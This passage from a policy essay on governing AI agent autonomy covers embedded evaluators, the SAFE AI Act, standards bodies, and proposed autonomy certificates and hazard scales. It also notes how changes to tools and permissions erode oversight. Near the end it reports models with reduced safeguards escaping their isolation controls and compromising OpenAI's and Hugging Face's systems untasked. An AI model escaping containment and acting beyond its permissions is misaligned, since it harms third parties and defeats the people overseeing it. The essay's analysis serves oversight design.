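In the essay where he proposes speed limits, Amodei also lists risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and pacing the frontier as principles for legislation. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. Anthropic unilaterally committed to embedded evaluators and has begun working with them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in November with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, under protocols covering issues such as conflicts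 of interest, disputes and publication.

Government is also pushing for outside assessment. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by December 31. The hazard-scale proposal would go further and station federal examiners inside the companies. The duty to accept outside assessment has spread quickly without a shared vocabulary, probably because an assessor on the premises can ask what a term means and inspect the system it describes.

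The bipartisan SAFE AI Act is the most likely of the three serious frontier AI bills before Congress to produce official levels. The bill, still a discussion draft, would let CAISI require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight" and to limit the growth of capabilities. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The levels would grade oversight rather than a model's capabilities, so CAISI would have to define "meaningful", which California's law does not do.

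Most of the bill's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed. Even if Congress passed it this month, they would start in June 2028, three months after the date by which OpenAI hopes to have a true automated researcher. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so they avoid the worst of the danger that the Institute for Security and Technology described.

### Standards still in progress

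NIST began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Its early work covered security, how different agents can work together, and how to verify an agent's identity and authority. Identity and authority are relevant to granted autonomy because a system that checks an agent's credentials can also check its permissions. The initiative did not set out to create levels of autonomy.

The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, started a best-practice programme in October 2026. The institute has testing experience, so good guidance from it could shape how others measure autonomy. However, it has no statutory powers to access models, which the parliamentary committee names as another gap, so the programme depends on companies' cooperation.

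The joint ISO and IEC committee on AI has a project on guidance for human oversight. In Europe, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC has been drafting standards to support the AI Act, including one on logging, transparency and human oversight. Once the EU has formally listed such a standard, companies that follow it are legally presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. The European draft on oversight could therefore shape how companies apply the Act's requirement for oversight that suits a system's "level of autonomy".

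| Effort | What it would make common | Part of autonomy covered | Adoption by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Outline of a safety framework | None required | 20 signatories; 12 with frameworks a year ago |
| Frontier Model Forum reports | Descriptions of practice | Autonomy as one risk among several | Members keep their own definitions |
| METR's time horizon | Measurement | Capability | Widely cited, but not a current threshold at the three leading developers |
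| OpenAI's November proposal | Measurement, then thresholds and duties | General capability and monitoring | OpenAI publishes its own perplexity scores |
| Hazard scale | Thresholds and duties | Loss of control | Proposal only |
| Anthropic's recommendations | Standard of proof | Sabotage and automated research | No common rule; partly reflected in Anthropic's own plans |
| Embedded assessors | Duty | Whatever the assessors examine | Under way at Anthropic and OpenAI |
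| SAFE AI Act | Duties and levels of oversight | Oversight and automated research | Discussion draft |
| European oversight standard | Duty | Oversight | In preparation |

### How an autonomy certificate would work

Feng and colleagues propose a certificate for individual agents, which would harmonise labels for what an agent is allowed to do rather than what a model can do. An outside body would issue the certificate, whereas manufacturers assign SAE driving levels themselves. No such body seems to exist yet.

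The applicant, the agent's developer, would describe the model, prompts and tools, and the environment in which the agent works. It would also submit an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent stays at or below a certain level on the five-level scale. For example, a company that sells an agent for paying invoices might claim level 4 because the agent prepares payments by itself but a person approves each batch.

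The certifying body would check the argument and could run its own tests, such as the procedure that adds user involvement until an agent succeeds. If satisfied, it would issue a digital certificate stating the highest level at which the agent may operate with those specifications in that environment. Because the certificate applies to that combination, a substantial change to the specifications or the environment should end it and require a new assessment.

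Other developers and other agents could then read the certificate. A bank's software might accept payment requests only from agents certified at level 4 or below, so that a person is involved in approving them. Feng and colleagues also expect the certificates to help people assess risks and design safety frameworks.

The bank's rule has a weakness, because on this scale the user can be another AI system. If a fully autonomous purchasing agent approves every batch, the invoice agent still operates at level 4 and its certificate is accurate, but no human has approved the payment. For a chain of agents, the certificate would have to cover the whole chain or state whether the approver is human.

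### When tools and permissions change

An agent usually changes after it is tested. Suppose the invoice agent is certified on Monday. On Tuesday, a customer connects a tool that sends payments directly to the bank. On Wednesday, a manager turns on automatic approval for invoices under $500. If 200 such invoices arrive each day, the agent can now spend almost $100,000 a day without human approval. On Thursday, the model's supplier replaces it with a stronger one.

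The developer that holds the certificate made none of these changes. The certificate lasts a day if every change cancels it, but it soon stops matching the agent if none does.

A better design would certify a range of permitted settings. Eight optional tools, each of them off, available with approval or freely available, give 6,561 combinations, far too many to test. The certifying body could test the most permissive combination and allow anything more restrictive. Each time the agent started, software would compare its settings with the certificate and mark the certificate as invalid if the settings fell outside the range.

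This shortcut can fail because removing a tool sometimes makes an agent more autonomous. For example, if the customer disconnects the messaging tool that the invoice agent uses to ask about suspicious bills, the agent can do less, but its user is also less involved. The certificate would therefore need a list of controls that must stay on, as well as a limit on tools and permissions. Even then, customers who run the agent on their own computers might be able to remove those controls.

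The hazard scale has almost the opposite problem. Its levels seem to attach mainly to models ("the riskier the model, the stronger the protections"), so a customer's settings would not affect them. The invoice agent's level would stay the same after Tuesday's and Wednesday's changes, even though the agent had gone from preparing payments to making them. Only Thursday's change would be likely to affect the level.

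New tools can also make a model more capable without retraining. Examiners could allow for this by testing each model with the strongest tools they can find and retesting when better ones appear. The hazard level would then be a worst-case estimate, which is suitable for deciding how to guard a model but of little help in deciding how closely to watch one customer's agent.

The Hugging Face breach shows why the scale cannot ignore settings. According to OpenAI's October account, its models were running with reduced safeguards, to allow full testing of their cyber skills, when they got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's, though nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. A hazard level based on the safeguarded customer version would have been too low for the version inside the laboratory. The proposal's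 embedded examiners might have noticed the difference, since they would have full access to facilities and models. However, they would work at AI developers, not at the businesses that use agents.

Biosafety practice considers the organism and then the work planned with it, and the two schemes could be combined in a similar way. A model could have a government hazard level, and each use of it could have a certificate that limits tools and permissions according to that level. ExxonMobil already does something similar within one company with its pair of scales. When several companies are involved, the company deploying the agent usually sees most of the changes. But the certificate goes to the developer, and the hazard scale's examiners work with the model's maker, so both schemes would still need to require the deployer to report when it gives an agent more to do.
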